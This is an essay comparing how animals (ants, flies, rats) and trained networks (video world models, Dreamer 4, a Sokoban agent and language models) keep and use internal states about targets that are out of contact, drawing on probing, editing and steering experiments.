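Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, found that flies could remember a direction overnight. They kept 29 flies walking on balls for days with a single bright bar to steer by. On some nights they turned the bar off for 12 hours, during which the flies mostly walked in circles. The next day, the flies' direction differed from the previous day's by 28.6° on average, compared with 23.9° when the bar had stayed on. Random directions would differ by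 about 90°.

This doesn't mean that the bump can last for 12 hours. Weisman and colleagues didn't record it, and they note that in half-hour experiments the relation between the bump and the visible bar sometimes changes by itself. The fly might store its goal in some other way, or it might have been born with a slight brain asymmetry that favours one direction, in which case there would be no memory to lose. Even if there is a memory, a goal specifies what to do, so it meets the criterion as trivially as the cook's intention did. The more interesting finding is that the goal can have no visible effect for hours and then guide the fly again when the bar comes back.

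### Can a rat think of another place at will?

Neither the ant nor the fly seems to choose when to lose contact with its target. Rats may have more control. Their hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in certain spots. Researchers can work out where the rat is from the pattern of firing across many of these cells. While the rat is resting or asleep, the cells sometimes fire in sequences that trace a route somewhere else, which is called replay. Each sequence takes about a tenth of a second, and the route can be related to where the rat goes next, but nobody knows whether rats control replay.

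Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, gave rats a way to use the patterns directly. Each rat ran on a treadmill to a series of goals in a virtual arena while the researchers trained a computer to read its location from its place cells. They then disconnected the treadmill. In one task, the rat could move through the arena only by producing the pattern for the place it was to move to. Three rats managed this and a fourth failed. The three took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 when running. The rats kept still in 10 of the 161 trials and reached the goal in all 10.

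In the other task, the rat stayed in the middle of the arena and used its place cells to move an object to the goal and hold it there. The treadmill stayed still for at least 8 seconds on 38 occasions, the longest lasting 44 seconds. In 34 of these periods, the rat was guiding the object to the goal or keeping it there. Performance looked much worse when the researchers shuffled the goals in their analysis, so the rats weren't producing patterns at random.

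The activity for a distant place also resembled the rat's activity when it was actually there, although in the object task the match was as good only over longer stretches of time. This kind of evidence seemed to be missing in the case of seeing and imagining a cup, where we couldn't tell whether the same state occurred with and without the target.

Although the pattern was decoupled from the rat's own location, the rat could still see the (virtual) goal throughout, as well as the effect of each pattern as it went along. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, removed these cues. Six rats first explored the two arms of a Y-shaped maze. They then stayed near a port in the middle, where they couldn't see the ends of the arms. When a rat's place cells produced the pattern for the end of the target arm, a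 tone sounded and the rat could collect a reward at the port. The target arm changed every three days, and only the reward indicated which one it was.

All six rats earned the maximum number of rewards in at least some sessions. The pattern for the target was about twice as common as in earlier sessions, when the rats had earned rewards by turning their heads. The pattern for the near end of the same arm didn't become more common. In each rat, 65 to 75 per cent of the rewarded patterns either represented only the target or jumped straight there from the rat's location, and at most 4 per cent ran through the places in between. The super-sunflower could reach the sun's evening position only by turning until evening, but these rats' place cells could represent the target without first representing the places on the way.

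Coulter and colleagues conclude that rats can deliberately activate patterns for distant places, but "deliberately" may be too strong. Animals tend to do more of almost anything they are rewarded for, so a rat might produce more of the right pattern without aiming at it, much as people can learn to relax a muscle without knowing how they do it. This explanation works less well for Lai's rats, who had to reach a new goal on each trial after fairly little training, but those rats could see the goal. The missing experiment would use goals that change between trials and are also hidden. For example, researchers could teach rats that each of several sounds stands for a different hidden place, then test whether the rats can produce the right pattern as soon as they hear the sound, including patterns they have never had to produce before.

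### Three different orders

We can now compare the animals on time without contact, range of uses and control:

| State | Time without contact | Uses | Control over the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's home vector | about four days for direction, less for distance | mainly getting home | none shown |
| Fly's heading bump, standing in the dark | sometimes over 30 seconds | several, such as keeping a course and returning to an odour | none shown |
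| Rat's pattern for a distant place | up to about 30 minutes after exploring it, in Coulter's experiment | probably several, including choosing a route | some, after training |

The ant ranks first on time, the rat second and the fly last. On control, the rat ranks first and the other two are tied. The order for uses is less certain. According to *The internal maps of insects*, insects can use the home vector at any time and can store other vectors, so we might count getting back to a good feeding place as a second use. Even then, the ant probably wouldn't rank first. The order isn't the same on all three scales, so neither the ant nor the rat ranks above the other overall.

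The times aren't quite comparable either. The 30 minutes was the maximum length of Coulter's sessions, and rats can presumably remember a maze for much longer. It also measures the time since the rat's last visit, while each pattern was brief. The ant may have held its vector continuously or stored it and recovered it on release, and the experiments on captive ants don't show which.

I doubt that how long a state lasts matters most, since a knot in a handkerchief lasts longer than any of these states. How long an animal keeps a state may depend mainly on how soon the information goes out of date. Ziegler and Wehner make this point about ants, whose home vector changes with every trip while the landmarks around the nest stay the same. Most ants in their experiment could still use those landmarks after 20 days, although an ant forages for only about a week of its life.

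Control seems closer to what Smith meant by exploiting a separation. An ant's home vector is about where the ant is now, and as far as we know, the ant can't set it to another place to find out which way home would be from there. A rat that could do this with its place cells could compare routes before taking one. Replay looks like a mechanism for that, but it also happens while rats are asleep, when they have no route to choose.

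## Do trained networks that see and act pass the test?

The experiment that is missing for rats would be easier to run on a trained neural network, because researchers can record the activity of every unit, show the network exactly the same scene twice, and change one part of its activity while leaving the rest alone. Once they have decided what to measure, they can test decouplability much more directly than in an animal.

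### A procedure for networks

For a network, we can turn the working criterion for decouplability into six steps:

1. **Name a target**, such as the position of a ball. If we leave this until later, we may find some quantity that matches the network's activity by chance.
2. **Look for information about it.** Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable off the network's activity, and test it on new cases. This rules out states that have nothing to do with the ball.
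3. **Cut off the input.** Hide the ball and anything else that would give it away, such as its shadow. This rules out states that last only while the ball is in view.
4. **Compare the state with the hidden ball.** Also check what the probe reads when there was never a ball, and how well a mere copy of the last view would do. This rules out lucky guesses and mere inertia.
5. **Change the state** so that the probe reads a different position, and see whether the network's behaviour changes to suit. This rules out information that the network never uses.
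6. **Restore the input** and see whether it corrects any error. This rules out a state that runs on regardless of the ball.

The working criterion doesn't require the last step, which comes from Smith's account of reconnection.

Suppose a ball rolls 10 units per frame and goes behind a screen after frame 2. Two networks watch it, and a probe reads the ball's position from each:

| Frame | Ball | True position | Probe on network A | Probe on network B |
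|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | visible | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | hidden | 30 | 29 | 20 |
| 4 | hidden | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| 5 | hidden | 50 | 47 | 20 |
| 6 | hidden | 60 | 56 | 20 |
| 7 | visible | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Network A's error grows by 1 unit per frame, like the slow super-sunflower's, and disappears when the ball returns. Network B's state persists, but only by inertia, and by frame 6 it is off by 40 units. Both networks are right at frames 2 and 7, so we need the readings from while the ball is behind the screen to tell them apart. If the ball had stopped at 20, network B would have been right throughout.

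Suppose network A controls a gripper, which reaches behind the screen at frame 6 and can catch the ball from up to 3 units away. The gripper goes to 56 and misses. If we change the network's activity so that the probe reads 60, the gripper should go to 60 and catch the ball. If it still goes to 56, the network wasn't using the information the probe found, at least for reaching. We should also try a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter the reach.

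Network A might still be coasting, like the sunflower with the heavy head. To find out, we could put a wall at 50 that the network can see before the ball disappears. The ball would bounce and be back at 40 by frame 6, but a coasting state would still read 56.

### Harding's three conditions

Parts of this procedure follow Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and says how to test them in a network. Harding's examples are about language, but the conditions suit any network that performs a task:

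- **Information:** the network's activity carries information about a property. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows this.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

It is difficult to test whether a network uses the information because we don't know how the rest of the network extracts it, and a probe is only a stand-in for that process. Harding proposes looking for a change that makes *every* plausible probe less certain about the property while leaving the activity otherwise as it was. If the network does worse at its task after the change, it was using the information. For example, a probe that gives a 90 per cent chance that the ball is moving left and 10 per cent that it is moving right has an uncertainty, or entropy, of about 0.47 bits. A change that moved the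 probe to 50 per cent each would raise this to 1 bit, the maximum for two options. In practice, researchers can't try every plausible probe, and the same activity usually carries information about other things too, so real tests only approximate this one.

A probe by itself shows much less. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that a probe gives only an upper limit on the relevant information a network could be using. To test for misrepresentation, the paper suggests checking whether the network does better when researchers shift the probe's reading towards the truth, as we did with the gripper.

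*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition on the grounds that neither representing nor misrepresenting explains anything alone. This is true of the gripper, since we also need to know that it goes wherever the state directs it. But we still need the error to explain why the gripper missed.

None of Harding's conditions requires the object to be absent, so a network that guides a gripper to a ball in full view could meet all three. Cutting off the input is an additional requirement, and someone who thinks that seeing a cup involves representing it will say that this requirement is unnecessary.

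### What do video networks keep of a hidden object?

V-JEPA is a family of video networks from Meta, trained to predict hidden parts of a video. An *encoder* turns the visible parts into an internal code, and a *predictor* uses it to predict the code for the hidden parts instead of their pixels. According to *Probing the Latent World* (2026), V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video.

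Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and recorded how often its prediction error was higher for the impossible one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on a video set called IntPhys, and 66 and 62 per cent on two others. On the IntPhys pairs about whether objects continue to exist, a smaller version averaged 85.7 per cent, against 51.4 for untrained networks. The smaller version did no better than untrained networks on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

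These scores don't measure the network's state while an object was out of sight. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined that state in V-JEPA 2. They drew pairs of scenes that were identical except in one band, where a ball either kept rolling or vanished. They hid the band from the network and had the predictor fill it in. Then they checked whether the prediction was closer to the encoder's code for the scene with the ball or for the scene without it.

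These are the percentages of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to "ball present", for the middle-sized of three versions of the network:

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | Moving ball | Moving ball, copy of last view | Stationary ball | Stationary ball, copy of last view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 100 | 83 | 80 |
| 0.53 | 18 | 92 | 63 | 98 |
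| 1.07 | 3 | 58 | 52 | 98 |
| 2.93 | 0 | 8 | 25 | 100 |

When there had never been a ball, the figure was at most 7 per cent from 0.53 seconds on. So the network loses track of a moving ball almost at once and tracks a stationary one only some of the time. Even network B, which just froze its last view, would do better.

Some information specific to the ball survives in the prediction, but usually too little to bring the prediction closer to the scene with the ball than to the scene without it. On a scale where 0 is the scene without the ball and 1 is the scene with it, the prediction for a moving ball scored 0.43 after 0.53 seconds. The prediction scored 0.14 when there had never been a ball, and a copy of the last view scored 0.87.

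The difference between the information the encoder had and what the predictor used was clearest when a box closed over the ball and carried it away. For 3.5 seconds, a probe detected whether there was a ball inside from the encoder's activity for the closed box, with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. But when the box opened after 0.53 seconds and the predictor had to fill in its interior, a probe trained on the encoder's code found a ball in only 2 per cent of the predictions, and in none after longer delays.

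Even the encoder's success isn't quite memory, because the encoder takes in the whole clip at once, including the frames that show the ball entering the box. The encoder is more like someone looking at a photograph of the ball going in than someone remembering it. The working criterion allows past contact with the target, but here a record of that contact is still part of the network's input.

The result also depends on how much else the network can see. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90 per cent of the surroundings as well, the middle-sized version kept track of the moving ball for about 1.1 seconds, though the smallest and largest versions still lost it. They suspect that the predictor fills a gap from the area around it when it can and uses the past only when it has to, but they haven't shown this. Since decouplability is an *ability*, the 1.1 seconds count in the network's favour. But they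 tested only what the predictor filled in, and nothing acted on its predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the state could guide anything.

### Training a network to keep track

Only 3,000 further training steps on scenes with boxes greatly improved the predictor's performance. It then put the ball in the opened box in every scene, even after 2.93 seconds, and almost never did so when no ball had gone in. The same program generated the training and test scenes, so we'd expect a high score. With natural video as the background, the predictor still put the ball in the opened box in 85 to 97 per cent of scenes.

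However, this network did badly at the last step of the procedure. Xie and Alanwar went back to the rolling ball and showed the network, at the end of the clip, that the band was empty. The predictor still put a ball in the band in at least 65 per cent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the hidden interval. They had trained another predictor on natural video in which a region disappears partway through. When they showed it the empty band, the share of scenes in which it put a ball there fell to 5 per cent by 0.8 seconds, so it did revise its prediction. But when it wasn't shown the empty band, it mostly kept the ball where it had last been visible, like network B.

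Training also raised the score on IntPhys, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. But practice on similar scenes without the box task raised it to 94.3, and that network still lost track of balls in closed boxes. Even practice on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in every frame raised it to 88.7. These figures suggest that a high score on IntPhys is weak evidence that a network keeps track of hidden objects, though they don't refute the 98 per cent score, because Xie and Alanwar's scoring differs from Garrido's.

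Cosmos, a video network from NVIDIA, differs in predicting each piece of a video only from earlier pieces. When a ball had gone into a box that stayed still, Cosmos gave signs of expecting it there in 97 per cent of scenes after about one second and 87 per cent after two. When the box moved, the figures were 53 and 23 per cent. The test compared these scenes with ones in which a ball left the picture just as the box closed, because Cosmos might otherwise have been expecting only a ball somewhere, not a ball in the box.

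### Looking away

An observer can also lose sight of an object by turning away from it. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, gave ten networks videos from cameras moving through rooms. They trained probes to read the direction of an object that had left the view. The networks' average errors ranged from 33° to 71°, compared with about 90° for random guesses. The most accurate network, Fast3R, may have seen some of the rooms in training.

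Recognising what is in view and keeping track of what isn't seem to be different abilities. DINOv2, which learned from still images, was the best at telling visible objects apart, but its error for objects out of view was 65°, compared with 36° for VideoMAE, which was much worse with visible objects. The same gap appeared in the case of recognising Anna only when she is present.

Yin and colleagues also trained probes to choose a movement towards a goal. Changing the goal turned the chosen movement by 30° to 46°, but giving the probe the correct goal didn't reliably bring the camera closer to that goal. Information can therefore affect an output without guiding it appropriately, which is why the procedure tests whether behaviour changes *to suit* the edited state.

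In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested networks that generate video. In one example, the first frame shows a cat on the floor, the instructions say that it jumps onto the bed, and the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should now be on the bed. In 9,600 videos from 23 networks, things tended to reappear in the state they were in when the camera turned away. Size didn't help. A version of the generator Wan with 14 billion parameters scored 0.62 on the state of returning things, while one with 1.3 billion scored 0.66.

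*World Observer* (2026) calls this failure a *frozen state* and distinguishes it from an *impostor state*, in which the thing has changed plausibly but not in the way it should have. An impostor state is harder to detect because the video looks right. We can recognise it only if we know, independently of the network, what should have happened while the camera was turned away.

### Learning inside a model of the world

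None of these video networks had to act on what it kept. The Dreamer agents do act, and they learn partly by running an inner model of their world without input from it, as an emulator does in imagery. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned in three stages:

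1. A network learned from recorded play to predict what the game would show next, given the actions so far.
2. It then learned to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the agent chose an action, the network predicted the result, and the agent chose its next action on the basis of that prediction, and so on. The agent became more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than expected. The predicting network stayed the same.

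In the third stage, the agent receives nothing from the game after the recorded opening. Each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so errors could build up, as they did for the super-sunflower in the shade. Hafner and colleagues reduced this problem by having the network predict clean versions of its internal code, and by slightly blurring its record of the past so that small mistakes mattered less.

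Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, and it used about a hundredth as much data as an earlier agent, OpenAI's VPT. If its inner model of the game had been badly wrong, practising inside that model would probably have taught it the wrong things. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) therefore treats success in helping an agent to act as a stronger test of an inner model than probing. It is a stronger test of the model as a whole, but it doesn't show which state stood for what.

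It is also unclear what the imagined states are about. Once the agent's choices differ from the recorded player's, it is practising on events that never happened. A state about such events meets the working criterion as trivially as an intention does. For an informative test, we can give the model actions that someone actually took, let it run without further input, and compare its predictions with what happened.

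*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports such a test on simulated block-moving tasks. After three frames of input, the model ran for five frames on the actions alone. In a task with a T-shaped block, a decoder could recover the block's position throughout, but its rotation was blurry. Other objects, which didn't matter to the task, were almost completely missing. So one state may be fairly well decoupled from the block's position, less so from its rotation, and hold almost nothing about the rest of the scene, which is another reason to name the target before testing for decoupling.

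Some evidence also suggests that predicting helps an agent while it acts. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a navigating agent that predicts what its own internal code will be in the near future. The agent collided with something in 18.05 per cent of test runs without this prediction and in 13.45 per cent with it. When it had to predict another network's code instead, it collided in 22 per cent of runs. But training with prediction changes the whole network, so the improvement doesn't show that any particular predicted state steered the agent round an obstacle. To show that, researchers would have to edit the predicted state and see whether the agent turned.

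In the 1990s, Chrisley's map-learner already predicted what it would sense after a move. In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to track their position from their own movements had developed units with regularly spaced firing fields, similar to those of grid cells in rats' brains. Despite this resemblance, the networks' code might work only while movement signals keep coming in. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from its own play, without human examples. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the Dreamer framework combines a running memory with the current observation, so its state is normally coupled to the game.

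### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play well although its designers gave it no model of the game. The agent's memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board and updates three times before each move.

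The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's memory did far better than probes on the board. This baseline matters because the agent's moves depend on the board, so a probe might have predicted them even if the agent had planned nothing. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

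Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They used puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. Each type of edit had 200 puzzles, and the table gives the percentage of successes:

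| Layer of the network | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits did much worse on average, though their results varied a lot. This is good evidence for Harding's use condition, since after an edit the agent carried out a different plan that also solved the puzzle, rather than just playing worse. One limitation is that the researchers had to block the short route at every step, perhaps because the agent would otherwise have worked it out again from the board.

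Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that V-JEPA 2 spreads information about a moving ball's direction so widely over its activity that controlling the encoded direction takes coordinated changes in dozens of dimensions. So a network may still be using information even if a small edit has no effect.

Like intentions, the agent's plans trivially meet the working criterion for decoupling, so Ward's test for directive states is more useful here. I think the plans for boxes probably pass it. A state that directs the agent to push a particular box left can lead to different behaviour, because the agent may have to take one path or another around the box to reach its right-hand side. The state also seems to make a specific contribution, since changing the direction for one square changes where that box goes.

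The agent may still depend on seeing the board. The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so the agent could be checking each part of its plan against it as it goes. Xie and Alanwar cut off the input but didn't edit the network's state, while Bush and colleagues edited the state but left the board in view. One could combine the two methods by blanking out the board once the agent has formed a plan, editing the plan, and seeing whether the agent carries out the edited version from memory.

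### Did the designer build it in?

One might object that Dreamer 4 runs without input only because engineers wrote a program that makes it do so. On this view, Dreamer 4 is like the thermostat's strip with an added heater and timer.

But the engineers supplied much less in the case of Dreamer 4. They decided when the network would run on its own predictions, but it learned what to predict from recordings. V-JEPA 2's designers trained it to fill in hidden regions, but it usually leaves out the ball, so having an offline mode doesn't guarantee that a network's state will be accurate. Natural selection presumably also gave animals some of their offline modes, such as replay during sleep, and we don't conclude from this that animals fail the test.

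The objection is stronger when it concerns which system has the ability. Dreamer 4 practises offline because a training program cuts off the game and feeds the network's predictions back in. After training, the agent plays by responding to the frames it receives. If it has no way to start an imagined run for itself, the agent as currently organised can't use its states offline, and only the agent together with the training program passed the test. That distinguishes it from a person who stops while loading a car to think about where the suitcases will go. Lai's rats, which could produce the pattern for a distant place while standing still, seem closer to that person.

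The objection has less force against the Sokoban agent. Its designers gave it a memory and time to update that memory, but it learned the rest from rewards for solving puzzles. Its ability to use extra time emerged during training together with the decodable plans, as we'd expect if the plans were responsible for that ability.

### Does a simulation contain a real target?

Most of these networks never deal with real balls or boxes. Perhaps, then, there is nothing for their states to be decoupled from.

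This depends on where the supposed target is. When an agent plays Minecraft, the game runs as a program separate from the agent. A tree in the game is a state of that program. It can change while the agent looks elsewhere, and it affects the agent only through the frames the agent receives. Researchers can block the frames and compare the agent's state with the program's. That is enough for the criterion, even if we describe the target as a pattern in a computer's memory instead of a tree.

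In a generated video, by contrast, no separate program tracks whether the cat is on the bed, so when the camera turns away, there is no cat for the network to be right or wrong about. The video may not match its instructions, but the network hasn't lost contact with anything. Xie and Alanwar's ball is an intermediate case. They drew one scene in which the ball carried on and one in which it vanished, and the network received the same visible input from both. Neither scene was the real one, so "ball present" is the right answer only because balls don't normally vanish.

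Harding avoids part of this problem by making representation relative to a task. We choose a task and a property, then ask whether the network uses information about the property to do the task. This works equally well for real and simulated balls, but it leaves open whether a network's states are about anything when nobody is interpreting them. Harding mentions Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a network's states can be about the world only if its task involves the world. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. For example, if a state represents the ball when the task is to catch it, we couldn't assume that the state also does so when the task is to avoid the ball.

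A robot would be a better test subject because the cup in front of it is clearly real. One version of V-JEPA 2 predicts the results of actions and can plan a robot arm's movements, but Xie and Alanwar didn't test that version. An experimenter could cover the cup, edit the network's state so that a probe decodes a position ten centimetres to the left of the cup, and see where the arm reaches.

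## Are the internal states of language models independent of target and context?

An experimenter can cut a robot off from a cup by covering the cup. It is less obvious what cutting a language model off from its target would involve, because a model that receives only text has no object in front of it to cover. The answer depends on how such a model computes.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words such as "-ing", and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and further calculations transform the result. For example, the vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but a few layers later it differs between "the river bank" and "the savings bank". From the last token's final vector,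 the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, a program compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that control the calculations, so that the actual next token becomes more probable.

After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, so the same text produces practically the same vectors every time. The model stores the vectors of earlier tokens to use when processing later ones, but it could recompute them from the text at any time.

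### Three possible targets

Suppose I tell a language model that a cup was on the shelf and that Anna has moved it to the sink, and then ask where the cup is. The model answers "in the sink". It relies on my sentence about Anna, which is a sign of where the cup is and is still in the input when the model answers. If I deleted that sentence, the model could only guess. The model's state therefore fails the working criterion for the same reason as the state of the snake following a smell trail, even though it seems fully decoupled from the cup because nothing that happens to the cup now can affect the model.

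Suppose I ask a model which country Nantes is in. The word "Nantes" prompts the answer but doesn't indicate what it is. That information comes from the model's parameters, which changed when it was trained on text about Nantes. The model's state leads it to "France" while neither the city nor any sign of its location is acting on it, much as a friend's question can make me remember something. So information a model learned in training can meet the criterion even when information it has just read doesn't.

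This assumes that the state is about the city. It might instead be about text, and then the result changes:

| Possible target | Is it acting on the model? | Does the state meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Nantes | only if the input describes it | yes, for facts learned in training |
| The words so far | yes, at every step | only if it still works when the model can't use those words |
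| The words to come | no, they don't exist yet | trivially, as an intention does |

### Is the state about Nantes or about "Nantes"?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how vectors computed from text could be about anything except text. They retell a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a superintelligent octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its messages about coconuts may make sense to them, but one might conclude that the messages mean nothing in themselves, because the octopus has only ever dealt with signals.

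Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that only one of them matters here, the connection between a representation and the thing itself. Linking the vector for "dog" to the vector for "pet", or even to a picture of a dog, only links representations to one another. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for the connection that matters:

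1. The state stands in a suitable causal relation to the thing, so that it carries information about it.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

On the first condition, they point out that the world affected the people who wrote the training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts are still about it because other people have told us about it. A language model is connected to the world in a similar way, through what people have written.

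The second condition is harder to meet, because next-token training rewards a model only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which people rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true. Internal states that help the model give true answers then persist partly because of how the world is.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the same kind of theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs. Suppose most of the people ranking answers think Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will reward "Sydney", and training will favour whatever states produce that answer. Where these people are right, the states track both the facts and the beliefs,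 so the history of selection doesn't clearly determine which of the two they represent.

One could reply that a pupil whose teacher thinks Sydney is Australia's capital still has thoughts about Australia and not about the teacher. But the pupil may also interact with Australia in other ways, such as by going there, and a text-only model doesn't. A better example for Coelho Mollo and Millière would be a model that engineers reward whenever a program it writes runs correctly, since nobody's beliefs determine whether the program does.

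A similar question arises about vision. Only light reaches my eyes, so why is my visual state about the cup instead of the light? Burge's answer was constancy, meaning that the state stays the same while the light varies. We can apply this answer to text. If a state occurs whether the user writes "Nantes is in France" or expresses the same fact in Japanese, it is hard to see the state as being about particular words. Anthropic reports evidence that its Claude models have a shared space of concepts for different languages. This counts against the narrowest text-based reading, but a critic could still say that the state is about a pattern shared by texts in all these languages.

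Adding a camera wouldn't necessarily settle the question. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict these recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but it would have dealt only with recordings. They conclude that neither a body nor extra senses are necessary or sufficient for a state to be about the world.

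### A board that nobody describes

In board games, the target can be the state of the game rather than words or an ordinary physical object. In an early experiment from 2023, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. In Othello, a new disc turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. If Black opens with d3, the white disc on d4 turns black, although the move is listed only as "d3".

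The researchers found that the network had developed an internal representation of the board, and that changing this representation affected the network's behaviour. The network was therefore using information that the text didn't state. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively than they do for fine-tuning, that predicting moves may be enough to make such states represent the board. The rules make it a fact that d4 is now black, even if nobody has set out any discs.

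But the list of moves determines the board, and the whole list stays in the input. The network could work out the board from scratch before every prediction, so its success doesn't show that it retains anything from one prediction to the next. The edits are more informative. They show that the internal board can affect the network's behaviour even when it no longer matches the moves in the text, though not that it would persist without the text.

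### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model writing verse may need an internal state about words it hasn't written yet. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active at the break between the lines, although the researchers had expected the model to write word by word with little forethought.

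*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether these states affected the model's output. When the researchers suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model used other rhymes such as "habit" much more often. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a state for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which neither rhymes nor fits. The evidence is a few examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters.

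Maar and colleagues therefore ran simpler tests on 23 models with public parameters. They used ten rhymes and 105 first lines for each. To switch a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activity at the end of 85 lines of each kind and calculated:

**steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")**

They added this vector at a single token at the end of the first line and let the model write the second. For each switch, they generated 1,000 couplets from 20 first lines that they hadn't used to make the vector. One of these lines ended in "a bird's wing". Gemma 2 9B normally completed it with a line ending in "sing", but after steering it wrote one ending in "golden light". Models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering.

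This result could also arise if the vector altered only the model's record of how the first line sounded, and the model chose its rhyme at the end of the second. To test for earlier planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same model fill in the gap, as in "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the gap already made that rhyme more likely. Steering also affected earlier words when the models answered questions. For example, a model steered to answer "an eye" instead of "a heart" has to choose "an" first.

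Plans for a rhyme meet the working criterion only trivially, so Ward's test for directive states is again more useful, and the plans seem to pass it. Maar and colleagues generated 50 continuations of each first line and found that the same state at the end of that line could lead to many different second lines with the same rhyme. When they changed the state, the rhyme changed too.

The word "wing" also remained in the input throughout, as a cue that the next line should end in "-ing", but the steered models did not follow it. Their output depended more on the stored state than on a fresh reading of the first line. In normal use, the state comes from that line and agrees with it.

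Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may include a plan. Maar and colleagues call this *explicit* planning. It is weaker evidence for an inner stand-in, because the written plan becomes part of the input. The model can consult it as I consulted the stick on my sketch of the barn door.

### Thinking about aquariums

A planned rhyme soon appears in the model's text, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can keep in mind something unrelated to what it is writing. The researchers told Claude models to write a certain sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, they told the models not to think about the word.

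They then measured the cosine similarity between the model's activity at each token of the sentence and a vector for "aquariums", which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They used vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline. On average, every model scored above the baseline when told to think about the word, and higher than when told not to. Most models scored above the baseline even when told not to.

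The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In the oldest models tested, from the Claude 3 family, some trace of the word remained in the final layer, where it could have influenced the choice of the next token. In Claude Opus 4.1, the trace had fallen to baseline by the final layer, so the model could represent aquariums with practically no effect on the sentence it wrote.

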